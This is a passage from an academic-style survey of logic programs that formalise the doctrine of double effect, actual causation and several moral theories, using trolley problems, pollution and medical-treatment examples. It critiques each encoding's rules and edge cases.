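The consequences of an event include its effects, the consequences of a fluent include the events that depended on it, and the third rule joins these links into chains. For example, the push puts the man on `main(2)`, and the crash that kills him depends on his being there, so the crash is a consequence of the push. For convenience, everything that occurs or holds is also a consequence of itself.

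Saving somebody means that an event did not happen, and `consequence` covers only what did. One could run the program with and without the action and compare the results, but this would require a further program to process the answer sets. The authors instead define prevention by three conditions. An event E1 prevents an event E2 if:

1. E1 ends a fluent that E2 needs, or one that an earlier event in a chain leading to E2 needs.
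2. All the other preconditions of E2 hold.
3. E2 does not occur.

The program uses a second predicate, `hypConsequence`, to follow chains of events that never took place. It links events to their effects, and fluents to the events that need them, whether or not any of them occurred. Suppose the trolley hits the man on `main(2)`. This crash ends the fluent "trolley on `main(2)`", which the trolley needed to reach `main(3)` and then `main(4)`, where it would have hit the five. The five are on `main(4)` throughout, and the trolley never hits them. All three conditions hold, so the crash with the man prevents the crash with the five.

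The second condition is meant to guarantee that E2 would otherwise have happened, but it falls short because it checks only E2's own preconditions. If a boulder on `main(3)` would have stopped the trolley anyway, the program still wrongly counts the crash with the man as preventing the crash with the five. The program can also miss real preventions, because the printed rule rejects a prevention if another precondition of E2 is missing at any time. Suppose a child walks onto the track at time 1 and somebody stops the trolley just before it hits her. The program does not count this as prevention, because the child was not yet on the track at time 0. Neither problem affects the standard cases. Cases in which several events would each have been enough to cause a death raise further difficulties.

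### From the conditions to the verdicts

An event is *undesirable* if it ends a fluent that represents somebody's right, here the right to stay alive. It is *desirable* if it starts such a fluent, and *indifferent* if it does neither. Both crashes are undesirable, while pushing and switching are indifferent because neither directly kills anybody. Both actions therefore satisfy the first condition of double effect, that the act itself must not be bad.

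The authors combine the conditions on means and intentions into four rules, of which these are the first two:

```
impermissible(A, T) ← occurs(A, T),
    undesirable(E1), consequence(A, E1),
    desirable(E2), consequence(E1, E2)
impermissible(A, T) ← occurs(A, T),
    undesirable(E1), consequence(A, E1),
    undesirable(E2), prevents(E1, E2)
```

An action is impermissible if it leads to something bad which in turn produces something good or prevents something else that is bad. Two more rules cover agents who do harm by preventing something good. Both require that the action prevents an event E1 and that E1 then causes or prevents a further event. But `prevents(A, E1)` is true only if E1 never occurs, and in this program an event can cause or prevent something only if it occurs. As printed, these two rules can never apply, so an agent who stopped a rescue as a means to some good end would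 pass the test.

For proportionality, the program compares the number of people involved in the bad event with the number involved in the good one. The paper prints the rule for actions that cause something desirable and mentions that three similar ones are necessary. The one for preventing harm would be:

```
impermissible(A, T) ← occurs(A, T),
    consequence(A, E1), prevents(A, E2),
    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2),
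    weight(E1, N1), weight(E2, N2), N1 > N2
```

Two last rules make the agent act and enforce the result:

```
1{ occurs(switch, 0), occurs(push(group3, main(2)), 0) }1
← impermissible(A, T), occurs(A, T)
```

The first is a *choice rule*. The numbers before and after the braces are the minimum and maximum number of items that an answer set may contain, so exactly one of the two actions occurs at time 0. The second is a constraint that eliminates answer sets with an impermissible action. The authors also print what happens after a push, which they obtained by switching the constraint off:

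| Time | After `switch` | After `push` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `switch`; trolley runs from `main(0)` | `push` onto `main(2)`; trolley runs from `main(0)` |
| 1 | trolley runs from `side(0)` | trolley runs from `main(1)` |
| 2 | trolley runs from `side(1)` | crash with the man on `main(2)` |
| 3 | trolley runs from `side(2)` | |
| 4 | crash with the man on `side(3)` | |

The crash with the man is a consequence of the push and prevents the crash with the five, and both crashes are undesirable. The second rule about means therefore makes the push impermissible.

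After the switch, the crash on the side track is again an undesirable consequence. The crash ends the fluent "trolley on `side(3)`", but no chain leads from that fluent to the five, so the crash prevents nothing. The switch prevents the crash with the five by taking the trolley off `main(0)`. One death does not outweigh five, so no rule makes the switch impermissible. In the only remaining answer set, the agent throws the switch.

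In the first row of the table, the agent switches the trolley to the side track at time 0 while the trolley also runs along the main track, so at time 1 it is in two places. The printed answer set lists the next run on the main track as overtaken, although the only priority given in the paper is `crash` over `run`. Presumably the full program also gives running on the side track priority over running on the main track. Without such a rule, the trolley would continue along both tracks and kill all six people.

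Giving `switch` priority over `run` would not solve this. In this calculus, an event can overtake another merely by being possible, and throwing the switch is possible at time 0 even if the agent pushes the man instead. The trolley would then fail to run after a push, and because its position lasts only one moment, it would have no position at the next.

### Other numbers, and doing nothing

Berreby and colleagues report that throwing the switch becomes impermissible if the groups on the two tracks change places, because more people would then die. They do not mention that the program then has no answer set. Pushing the man is still impermissible, since his death is still a means, so the constraint eliminates both actions while the choice rule requires one of them. The program has no option to do nothing, which is what a person in this position would do.

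Changing the first number in the choice rule to 0 would add this option. The original scene would then have two answer sets, one in which the agent throws the switch and one in which he lets the five die. This fits double effect, which is a test of what an agent may do, not what he must do. A machine that has to act would still need a way to choose between the two, such as Pereira and Saptawijaya's preference for fewer deaths.

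The comparison of numbers also differs from the one in Hank's program. If one person is on each track, Hank may not change the switch, because his program requires him to save at least one more life than he takes. Here changing the switch is permissible, because the number of people killed is not greater than the number saved. Both readings of "proportionate" have defenders in ordinary moral thinking, but neither paper includes an argument for the one it uses.

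A worse problem is that the program compares one event with another and never adds up the totals, so its verdict can depend on how the modeller groups the people. Suppose there are two people on the side track. If the modeller enters the five people on the main track as a single group, the switch is permissible because 2 is less than 5. If the modeller enters them as five groups of one, each crash that the switch prevents involves one person, and the switch becomes impermissible because 2 is greater than 1.

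### The loop as an exercise

Berreby and colleagues do not encode the loop case, so it is a good test of whether their rules work on a case for which nobody designed them. The following is an exercise and not part of their paper. Only one fact about the tracks needs to change. In the original scene, a run from `side(3)` takes the trolley to `side(4)`. For the loop, we replace this effect with:

```
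effect(run(trolley, side(3)), on(trolley, main(4)))
```

The side track now leads back to the five. The events after `switch` are the same as before, and the trolley stops when it hits the man on `side(3)`. But this crash ends the fluent "trolley on `side(3)`", which now starts a chain that leads through `main(4)` to the crash with the five. The five are still there and the trolley does not hit them, so the crash with the man prevents the crash with the five. The rule that forbids the push now also forbids the switch.

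This result matches what double effect implies about the loop, and we reached it without changing the moral rules, labelling the killing or describing an imaginary scene with an empty side track. In this respect, the program works as promised. The push is also impermissible, so there is again no answer set unless we allow the agent to do nothing.

### What exactly was the means?

The program identifies *events* as means, and the modeller decides which effects belong to an event. A crash takes the trolley off its section of track, which stops it and saves the five. The crash also ends a life, which makes it undesirable. The push fails the test because both effects belong to the same event.

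Suppose we divide the crash in two, as the fluent calculus program does when it treats killing as a separate step:

```
crash(G, B): needs G and the trolley on B
             takes the trolley off B, G is hit
die(G):      needs G to be hit
             G is no longer alive
```

With these definitions, the crash prevents the deaths of the five and is indifferent, since being hit does not yet violate the right to stay alive. The man's death is undesirable, but it prevents nothing, because nothing that would have killed the five depends on his being alive. Neither rule about means applies, so the program permits the push.

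This is the excuse of Foot's cavers, who claim they only wanted to blow the fat man into small pieces, not to kill him. A defender of the 2015 program could reply that splitting the crash is unnatural, or that being hit by a trolley should also count as a violation of a right. Either reply would restore the verdict, but both rely on a judgement about how closely the collision and the death are connected. The program can derive that the collision was a means, but whether the death was one still depends on the modeller, whose decision is now less visible than a label such as `i_kill`.

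### Means without intentions

Berreby and colleagues merge two conditions of double effect because they argue that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it, and that an unintended side effect cannot be a means. They add that the two conditions are equivalent in a program unless it represents intentions explicitly.

There are two problems with this. First, people can intend a harm that is not a means to anything else. Suppose Hank has long wanted the man on the side track dead and throws the switch for that reason, without caring about the five. The events are the same as in the table above, so the program permits his action, although the doctrine requires that he not intend the bad effect. Second, Kamm holds that an agent can rely on a harm without intending it. If means and intended harms are the same by definition, the program cannot express her position on the loop case.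 The authors recognise this and cite triple effect as one reason to represent intentions in future work.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) represents intentions by extending an event calculus with *modal operators*, which apply to whole statements. For example, `I(a, t, φ)` means that agent `a` intends at time `t` that φ be true. Similar operators stand for knowledge, belief and obligation.

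The authors avoid ordinary predicates because these allow false inferences about states of mind. Suppose Moe is the owner of the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, we could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the detective knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts our assumption. The authors think that earlier logic programs for double effect are open to such contradictions once they deal with knowledge or intention.

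An action satisfies their version of double effect if all of the following are true:

- **F1:** The action is not forbidden.
- **F2:** Its net utility up to some time horizon exceeds a threshold γ.
- **F3a:** The agent intends at least one good effect.
- **F3b:** The agent intends no bad effect.
- **F4:** No bad effect is a means to a good one.

A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, requires a kind of counterfactual reasoning that is left for future work.

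For F4, they define means by a variant of Thomson's test. One effect is a means to another if the second no longer follows once we remove every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the first. (The printed formula keeps these statements and removes the rest, which must be a slip.) They admit that the definition is "far from perfect". If somebody hits a window with a bat, for instance, the test removes the statements about the window as well as those about the bat, so it trivially no longer follows that the window breaks.

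The conditions were tested on a bystander case and a footbridge case, each with two people on the main track, a utility of −1 for each death and γ = 0.5. The modeller enters the obligation to save the two people. Since the agent believes it has this obligation and knows what situation it is in, the program derives that the agent intends to save them. It derives no intention to harm the third person, even on the footbridge. Both actions pass F1 to F3, but pushing the man fails F4. Each computation took about a second or less.

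So although this program represents intentions, only the test for means separates the two cases, as in 2015. This creates a difficulty for triple effect, which the paper describes as allowing a harm as a means so long as the agent does not explicitly intend it. To encode that description, we would drop F4 and keep the other conditions, but then the program would also permit the push, which Kamm rejects. The program is missing a rule by which an agent who pushes a man in order to stop a trolley also intends the trolley to hit him.

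The intention operator is more useful for agents like the vengeful Hank. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Its action violates F3b, while the same action by the other car complies with the doctrine. Applying the test requires access to the car's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that this is impossible if only a system's inputs and outputs are visible, and that asking the system would mean relying on its honesty. In a later paper, *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) report that the calculus has also been used to model virtue ethics and weakness of will, and they sketch an algorithm for automating some of its proofs.

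One can also derive an agent's intentions from what it wants. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a causal model and a utility for each outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of an action if it would have had no reason to perform the action had that outcome been certain anyway. Suppose each death has a utility of −1. If the five were going to survive anyway, the bystander would leave the switch alone, so he intends to save them. If the man on the side track were going to die anyway, the bystander would still throw the switch to save the five, so he does not intend the man's death. A bystander who wants the man dead strongly enough has different utilities, and the full definition implies that he does intend the death.

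Applying this definition to the loop brings back the problem of closeness. If the trolley were going to hit the man and stop no matter what the agent did, the agent would have no reason to throw the switch, so he intends the collision. But if the model has a separate variable for the man's death, fixing that variable does not stop the trolley, and the agent would still have to throw the switch. By this definition, then, he intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend the man to die.

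## What counts as causing a death when several events lead to it?

To apply double effect, a program has to check whether the action caused the death and whether the death caused the good result. The death counts against the action only if the action caused it, and the death must not be a cause of the good result. The program's definition of a cause matters when a second event would have caused the same death, or helped to cause it at the same moment. It makes little difference in the three standard trolley cases, where a single chain of events leads to each death.

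### Two shortcuts

Camilo Sarmiento and four co-authors argue in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* that most ethical programs avoid defining causes by taking one of two shortcuts.

One way to model the deaths is to write them into the definition of the action. Pulling the lever then has the death of the man on the side track as a built-in effect, and doing nothing has the deaths of the five. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this makes pulling the lever bad in itself, because one of its built-in effects violates somebody's right to live. The action becomes much the same as shooting the man, only because of how the modeller described it. They recommend defining the action by its effect on the trolley's movement and deriving the deaths from that movement.

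Hank's program by Dietz Saldanha and colleagues does this, because `change` only turns the switch. Their footbridge program does not, because its starting fact for `throwdown` includes the heavy man's death. If the trolley could not move and the modeller made `downhill` abnormal, the program would still conclude that the throw kills the man. The objection is more serious here than in the lever example, because the built-in death makes the throw a direct kill. The fall itself could be what kills him, but then his death would contribute nothing to stopping the trolley, which is not how people usually understand the footbridge case.

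The other shortcut is to compare the state before the action with the state at the end and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the trolley turns, the bystander also counts as causing that death. Sarmiento and colleagues consider such errors unavoidable once other agents can act in the scene.

How much the error matters depends on the moral rule. Suppose there are two people on the side track and one on the main track, and the hitman shoots the two before Hank, the bystander, throws the switch. The comparison of states counts throwing the switch as causing two deaths and preventing one. A rule that weighs an action's harm against its benefit would therefore forbid it, even though the two people on the side track were already dead. The repaired version of Hank's rule compares the final states of his two options. The hitman's victims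 are dead in both, so there are two deaths if Hank throws the switch and three if he doesn't, and the program correctly selects throwing the switch.

### The but-for test

Lawyers have a simple test for causes, the *but-for test*. An act caused an injury if and only if the injury would not have happened but for the act. Some of the few ethical programs that model causation use this test, including the HERA system for robots.

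The test has trouble with *overdetermination*, where something else would have been enough to produce the injury anyway. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright distinguished two kinds: *preemption*, in which one event produces the injury before the other can, and *duplication*, in which the two produce it together. Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate both with a village that drinks treated river water. The village's plant can only treat water whose pollution is below a threshold. The river flows from a lake into which two factories discharge waste, one making internet-connected speakers and the other life-saving medicines. A treatment works normally cleans the medicine factory's waste first, but it is out of order, so either factory's waste alone is now enough to leave the village without water.

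In both versions of the example, the lake is polluted and the village has no water. In the preemptive version, the automated agent that runs the speaker factory starts production, and the medicine factory follows a few hours later. If the speaker factory had stayed idle, the medicine factory would have polluted the lake anyway, so the speaker factory is not a cause under the but-for test. The medicine factory isn't one either, because the lake was already polluted. In the simultaneous version, both factories start at once, and again neither is a cause under the test, because the other would have polluted the lake on its own.

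The same failure can reverse a trolley verdict. Suppose Ian pushes two heavy men off the footbridge together, and either man alone would have stopped the trolley. A program could apply Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test for means to each death separately. The five would have survived without the first man's death, because the second man would have stopped the trolley, and vice versa. Neither death therefore counts as a means, and pushing two men passes the test even though pushing one man fails it. Testing the two deaths together gives the right answer, but then the program needs a rule for deciding which harms to test together.

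### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Wright proposed the *NESS test* to replace the but-for test. Under this test, a condition is a cause of a result if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. This means that it belonged to a set of conditions that actually held beforehand and were together enough for the result, and that the set would not have been enough without it. The result may well have happened even without the cause. The idea that different sets of conditions can each be enough goes back to John Stuart Mill.

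The simultaneous version has two such sets. One contains the speaker factory's production alone, and the other contains the medicine factory's production and the broken treatment works. All these conditions held, and each factory's production is necessary in its own set, so both factories are causes.

The preemptive version is less straightforward. Sarmiento and colleagues say that only the set with the speaker factory has all its conditions met. But the medicine factory did produce waste, and its treatment works was broken. Its set lacks a lake that is still clean when the waste arrives, and the test excludes the medicine factory only if we count a clean lake among the conditions.

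Wright also insisted on separating causation from responsibility. In his account, courts assigning liability ask whether the defendant's conduct was wrongful, then whether it contributed to the injury, and finally whether other causes reduce or cancel the liability. Only the second question is purely factual. Sarmiento and colleagues want ethical programs to keep the causal question separate too. For example, the fact that one factory makes medicines and the other employs half the village may matter greatly to the moral verdict, but it doesn't affect which of them polluted the lake.

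### The NESS test as a program

The formal definition uses an action language in which time runs in steps and several events can occur in the same step. Each event has preconditions, effects, and *triggering conditions*. For an automatic event, the triggering conditions are just its preconditions, while for an action they also include the agent's decision. From an initial state and a list of actions with their times, one can derive a *trace*, the sequence of all the events and states that follow.

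The *actual effects* of some events E in a state S are those that were not already true:

actualEff(E, S) = { l : l is an effect of some event in E, and l ∉ S }

Flipping a switch to turn on a light that is already on therefore has no actual effect, though the flip still appears in the trace.

An event is a *direct NESS-cause* of a fluent if the fluent was false, the event made it true, and it has stayed true since. The direct causes of a compound condition are the direct causes of all its parts if they are joined by "and", or of every true alternative if they are joined by "or". The search for causes then goes backwards. If a direct cause is an automatic event, the causes of its triggering conditions become indirect causes of the result. The search stops at an agent's action, or at a special event at time −1 that stands for whatever happened before the scene began.

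The pollution example has four events:

| Event | Triggered by | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| speaker production | agent's decision | speaker waste, jobs for villagers |
| medicine production | agent's decision | medicine waste, doses of medicine |
| discharge | speaker waste, or medicine waste while the works is broken | lake over the threshold |
| plant fault | lake over the threshold | village without water |

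If both factories start at time 0, the discharge follows at time 1 and the fault at time 2, and at time 3 the village has no water. Tracing back from the loss of water leads to the fault, the discharge, production at both factories and the earlier breakdown of the treatment works, all of which are NESS-causes.

In the preemptive version, the medicine factory starts at time 1 and helps trigger a second discharge at time 2. By then the lake is already over the threshold, so this discharge has no actual effect on it. No causal chain leads from the medicine factory to the village, so only the speaker factory's action counts as a cause.

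Similarly, when a hitman has already killed the man, the diverted trolley cannot kill him, so no causal chain leads from the switch to his death.

The definition depends more on the modeller's choices than these results suggest. Another of the paper's examples adapts Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. A man strapped to electrodes receives a shock if a voltage source is on and at least one of three parallel switches is closed. The first switch is closed at the start. At time 0, one agent opens it and another closes the second switch. At time 1, a third agent closes the third switch while a fourth turns on the source. The definition counts closing the second and third switches and turning on the source as causes. It leaves out the first switch, which was open when the current flowed, although an earlier definition by Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski would include it.

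Here a redundant switch counts as a cause, though a redundant factory did not, because each switch has its own fluent while both factories act on a single fluent for the lake. Suppose the villagers only draw water the next day, after both discharges. With one fluent for the lake, only the speaker factory deprives them of water. If the modeller writes a separate fluent for each factory's pollution, both factories deprive them of it.

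In answer set programming, the central rules are, slightly simplified:

```
direct_ness(o(E,T), h(F,T+1)) ← initiated(E, F, T)
direct_ness(X, h(L,T+1)) ← direct_ness(X, h(L,T)), inertia(h(L,T), h(L,T+1))
ness(X, H) ← direct_ness(X, H)
ness(X, H) ← actual(X, Y), ness(Y, H)
actual(X, o(U,T)) ← ness(X, h(C,T)), automatic(U, C), occurs(U, T)
```

Here `o(E,T)` means that event E occurs at time T, and `h(F,T)` means that fluent F holds at time T. `initiated` is true only of actual effects. Under the second rule, whatever caused a fluent still counts as its cause for as long as the fluent stays true. The last rule gives the causes of an automatic event U with triggering condition C. None of the rules mentions factories or trolleys, so they don't have to be rewritten for a new scene.

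Sarmiento and colleagues prove that this translation is sound and complete, meaning that the program derives all the causes that meet the definition and no others. The theorems cover direct causes, indirect causes and the causes of automatic events, provided the modeller writes each condition as a list of alternatives with no redundant ones. If the modeller describes the scene incorrectly, the program will still derive incorrect causes.

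### Rescues and omissions

The definition has a large gap when applied to the trolley cases. On the footbridge, the five are alive at the start and stay alive. When a fluent has been true all along, its only NESS-cause is the special event before the scene began. The collision with the heavy man is therefore not a cause of the five's survival, so a rule against using a death as a means could not forbid the push. The program needs a relation like `prevents` in the 2015 program to forbid it. Sarmiento and colleagues leave such a relation for future work.

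The same feature means that a bystander who does nothing is not a cause of the five deaths, because he performs no event with an actual effect. Foot might have welcomed this result.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, treat omissions differently from the later definition, which two of them also worked on. They count an omission as an event whenever the agent could have acted and didn't. Its effects are the reverse of the action's, so not throwing the switch keeps the trolley on the main track and causes the five deaths. The distinction between killing and letting die then needs a separate rule, as it does in Hank's program.

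### Four questions about what might have happened

In the 2018 program, the but-for question no longer decides what is a cause. The program first traces chains of preconditions and effects, and then asks four questions about each decision that leads to an outcome:

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | If the agent had decided otherwise and all else had stayed equal, would the outcome have failed to occur? | With asylum, a man would not have killed himself. |
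| Cruciality | Was there no other way to bring the outcome about? | Only his doctor could have noticed his drug use early. |
| Extrinsic necessity | Without this decision, would the outcome have occurred whatever anyone did? | Somebody else would have taken the money from the floor. |
| Elicited necessity | Did the decision make the outcome unavoidable? | A cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can turn it off. |

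To answer these questions, the program builds a tree of simulations. It reverses each decision in turn, then the decisions that become possible as a result, until it has covered every combination. For example, a decision is crucial if the outcome never occurs in the simulations that have the same past but not that decision.

Berreby and colleagues think that extrinsic necessity tends to reduce an agent's responsibility and that the other three tend to increase it. For example, we don't hold a driver fully liable for hitting a jaywalker on a busy highway if another car would certainly have hit the jaywalker. They allow for exceptions, such as a gangster who commits a murder ordered by his boss and remains guilty even if another gangster would have done it.

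These questions help assess the speaker factory in the preemptive case. Its decision is not counterfactually valid, since the medicine factory would have polluted the lake anyway. But the medicine factory's agent could have held back, so the pollution was not extrinsically necessary, and the speaker factory cannot use necessity as an excuse. The program is less reliable about the medicine factory. Its rule for `causes` doesn't require a fluent to have been false before the event, so a second discharge into an already polluted lake still counts as a cause. The paper lists preemption and overdetermination as future work.

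The four questions don't distinguish between the standard trolley cases. Whether the agent throws the switch, turns the trolley onto the loop or pushes the man, the victim would otherwise have lived, nothing else could have killed him, and his death became unavoidable once the agent acted.

### Holding some facts fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the counterfactual idea but changed the test. A model in their approach consists of variables and equations that determine the value of each variable from others. Özcan, Alrajeh and Craven (2025), in *Reasoning About Actual Causality in Answer Set Programming*, explain the latest version, which Halpern published in 2015, with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's flies through the empty frame. The equations are:

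```
Suzy hits      = Suzy throws
Billy hits     = Billy throws and not Suzy hits
window breaks  = Suzy hits or Billy hits
```

Some events X are a cause of a result if they meet three conditions:

- **AC1:** X and the result both occurred.
- **AC2:** There are variables W such that, if we change X and hold W at their actual values, the result does not occur.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

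When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. To test Suzy's throw, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the window. Without her throw, the window stays whole, so her throw is a cause. To show that Billy's throw is also a cause, we would have to suppose that Suzy's rock missed, but it actually hit.

In the preemptive pollution case, this approach agrees with the NESS test, provided the model records which factory took the lake over the threshold. In the simultaneous case, the two productions form a cause only together. The speaker factory's production and the broken treatment works form another joint cause, since the treatment works would have cleaned the medicine waste if it had been working. Ian's two heavy men also form a joint cause of the rescue. A rule that forbids using deaths as a means, alone or jointly, would therefore forbid him to push them.

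Sarmiento and colleagues object that AC2 relies on situations that could not occur. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the window, so it makes little physical sense to remove her throw while holding his miss fixed. They quote Halpern conceding in a 2018 lecture that he was "sort of violating the way the world works". They also think that choosing what may be held fixed is a kind of policy decision, which has no place in a factual inquiry. The 2015 version weakens the second objection because it only allows variables to be held fixed at their actual values. The first objection still applies, but it isn't obvious that a test for causes must use only possible situations, since holding Billy's miss fixed isolates the path from Suzy's throw to the window.

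A more practical difficulty is that the second equation already encodes the fact that Suzy's rock arrives first. If Billy's arrived first, the modeller would have to write different equations, whereas in an action language only the times would change.

Özcan and colleagues automate this test with an answer set program for models with binary variables. It can check a proposed cause, find the causes within a proposed set of events that is too large, or list all causes of a result. It also finds the smallest sets of facts that must be held fixed, so a user can see why each counterfactual holds. On a benchmark of models with up to about 8,000 variables, the program answered all 500 queries of the first two kinds in under ten seconds each. It also completed the 187 queries of the third kind, where no candidate cause is given.

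Eiter, Geibinger and Liu, in *Answer Set Programming for Actual Causality*, criticise this encoding because it has to be rebuilt for every candidate cause. They also object to its use of `not`, which means "not known to be true", for variables whose values are all known. Their encoding marks false values with an explicit negation, reserves `not` for interventions, and handles variables with more than two values. Both programs make the Halpern-Pearl test faster to apply, but neither changes which events count as causes or includes a trolley case.

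### A simpler counterfactual definition

Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, look for the cause of an outcome in a history of actions. They remove an opening stretch of the history, skip any later actions that this makes impossible, and check whether the outcome still occurs. The cause is the shortest opening stretch whose removal prevents the outcome, provided the outcome held from the end of that stretch onward.

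In one example, a robot picks up a fragile object C, drops it, which breaks it, and then picks up another object D. The first two actions are the cause, and the third is irrelevant. The definition needs no recursion and can also handle outcomes such as "something is broken", which the Halpern-Pearl language cannot express directly.

Liu and Belle's account handles preemption badly. If the robot picks up C and then D, the two actions together count as the cause of its holding at least one of them, although the first was enough. Liu and Belle admit that some will find this counterintuitive, and they do not claim that their account is strictly better than others.

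Suppose that, in a trolley case, a hitman shoots the man on the side track, then Hank throws the switch and the trolley runs over the body. The trolley would have killed the man without the shot, so the shot alone does not count as the cause. The shortest stretch of events that does count includes both the shot and the switch, which makes Hank part of the cause of a death that occurred before he acted. Sarmiento and colleagues found this error in the comparison of first and last states.

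The following table applies the definitions to each case. For the Halpern-Pearl column, the model includes variables that record which event took effect first.

| Case | But-for | NESS | Halpern-Pearl | Liu and Belle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker factory first | neither factory | speaker factory | speaker factory | both |
| Both factories at once | neither factory | each factory | both jointly | both |
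| Hitman, then switch | neither | hitman | hitman | both |
| Bystander, loop or footbridge: death of the one | agent | agent | agent | agent |

### The engineer at the switch

In a railway example from the literature on causation, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train reaches its destination at the same time as it would have on the left-hand track. Did she cause it to arrive?

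In *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality*, Gelfond, Fandinno and Balai (2023) conclude that she did not cause the train's arrival by flipping the switch. They give the switch a third, neutral position in which the train would not arrive. The arrival then depends only on the switch not being in neutral, which was already true before she touched it. One can derive the arrival either from her flip or from the switch having stayed out of neutral all along. Their definition selects the second derivation because it uses fewer causal laws, so the only cause is the train's approach.

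The corresponding trolley case is a loop with nobody on it. Suppose Ned turns the trolley onto the empty loop, and it comes round and kills the five from behind. By the but-for test, he did not cause their deaths, because they would have died anyway. A description like that of Gelfond and colleagues, with equal travel times, would give the same answer. Under the NESS definition he did cause them, because throwing the switch triggered the trolley's run onto the loop, which ended in the collision. The Halpern-Pearl test gives either answer, depending on whether the model has separate variables for the two routes.

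The moral verdict depends on how many deaths Ned caused. If he caused five deaths and saved nobody, his action fails the proportionality condition of the doctrine of double effect. If he caused none, turning the trolley was pointless but harmless, and the doctrine gives no reason to forbid it.

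## Can the same method handle several moral theories, whole plans and speech?

The number of deaths Ned caused matters for double effect. A utilitarian uses the facts about his choice to compare turning the trolley with leaving it alone. A program that works out what happens without using moral rules should be able to pass the result to either theory.

### Separate models for the Good and the Right

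Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divide such a program into four models:

- an action model, based on the event calculus of their 2015 program, which works out which events occur and which fluents hold
- a causal model, which links each event to its consequences
- a model of the Good, which rates events as good or bad
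- a model of the Right, which derives verdicts on actions from the causal links and, where a theory needs them, the ratings

The action and causal models contain no ethics. Each statement about what happens has a label for the simulation it belongs to, so the agent can try several actions on the same scene. Hank's program needed a similar label to distinguish the real scene from the imagined one.

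There are two models of the Good to choose from. In the one based on values, an event is good if it displays a value such as helpfulness, bad if it displays the opposite, and otherwise neutral. The one based on rights has no neutral events as long as people are involved:

```
bad(E, M)  ← right(M), effect(E, involves(X)), effect(E, neg(M))
good(E, M) ← right(M), effect(E, involves(X)), not effect(E, neg(M))
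```

An event that involves people is bad if it violates the right M and good if it does not. To weigh an event, the program multiplies the number of people by a weight for their group and a weight for the right or value.

The test case is a doctor who simulates three experimental treatments on 100 patients each. With Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The last two columns add up the consequences under each model of the Good, with all weights set to 1:

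| Treatment | Cured | Dead | Unchanged | Total, helpfulness | Total, right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The paper reports which treatments each theory of the Right permits:

| Theory of the Right | Good as helpfulness | Good as respect for the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: choose the best total | Gamma | Alpha |
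| Benefits must at least equal costs | Beta, Gamma | all |
| Choose the least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |
| Never cause a killing | none | none |
| Kant: never treat people merely as means | none | none |

Each row of the table uses a different model of the Right, and each column uses a different model of the Good. The causal links and the description of the treatments are the same in every cell.

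Under act utilitarianism, the program switches from the treatment that cures the most people to the one that cures the fewest. The cause is the `not` in the rule for rights. A patient whose illness does not change has not lost the right to life, so the program counts the unchanged illness as a good event, and Alpha leaves 65 patients unchanged. I doubt many utilitarians would accept that, but the modular design makes it easy to find the responsible rule.

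The rule for Kant's principle is also too strict. It forbids an action that leads to any event involving people unless that event is the aim of the action. It would therefore forbid a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one as ill as before, even though the doctor would not have used that patient as a means to anything.

The framework's printed causal model, like the NESS definition, leaves out preventions, so the rule about means cannot forbid the push on the footbridge. The comparison of benefits and costs does forbid the push, but it also forbids throwing the switch, because it gives no weight to preventing a death.

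### Several agents and omissions

Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia extended the framework in *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021). ACE, which stands for action, causality and ethics, allows several agents to act at the same time, represents omissions, and assesses plans as well as single actions. Bourgne explains in *Éthique et causalité* (2023) that a new scene requires a modeller to rewrite the initial situation, the events, the agents' actions and the ethical specifications, such as the value of a life. The rules for time, causation and the theories of the Right stay the same. The causal layer can use a definition based on the NESS test.

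Bourgne reduces the trolley cases to two causal structures. Throwing the switch kills one person and separately saves five, whereas the push kills one person and that death saves the five. His sample rule for double effect is the same as the 2015 rule about a bad event that leads to a good one, so it distinguishes the two cases once the program has "save" events.

Scenes with several agents raise the question of how far one person is responsible for another's decision. In Berreby and colleagues' 2018 program, an event can cause or prevent an automatic event, but it can only enable or exclude another person's decision. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John only enables Pat's action. The program also counts each omission only once, because an action that an agent has passed up is no longer possible at the next moment.

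### HERA and its equations

A group in Freiburg and Denmark used a simpler representation. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017), present a software library that applies several principles to a *causal agency model*. Such a model consists of the available actions, their possible consequences, an equation for each consequence, the agent's intentions and a utility for every action and consequence. The bystander case needs two equations:

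```
one dies  := throw switch
five die  := not throw switch
```

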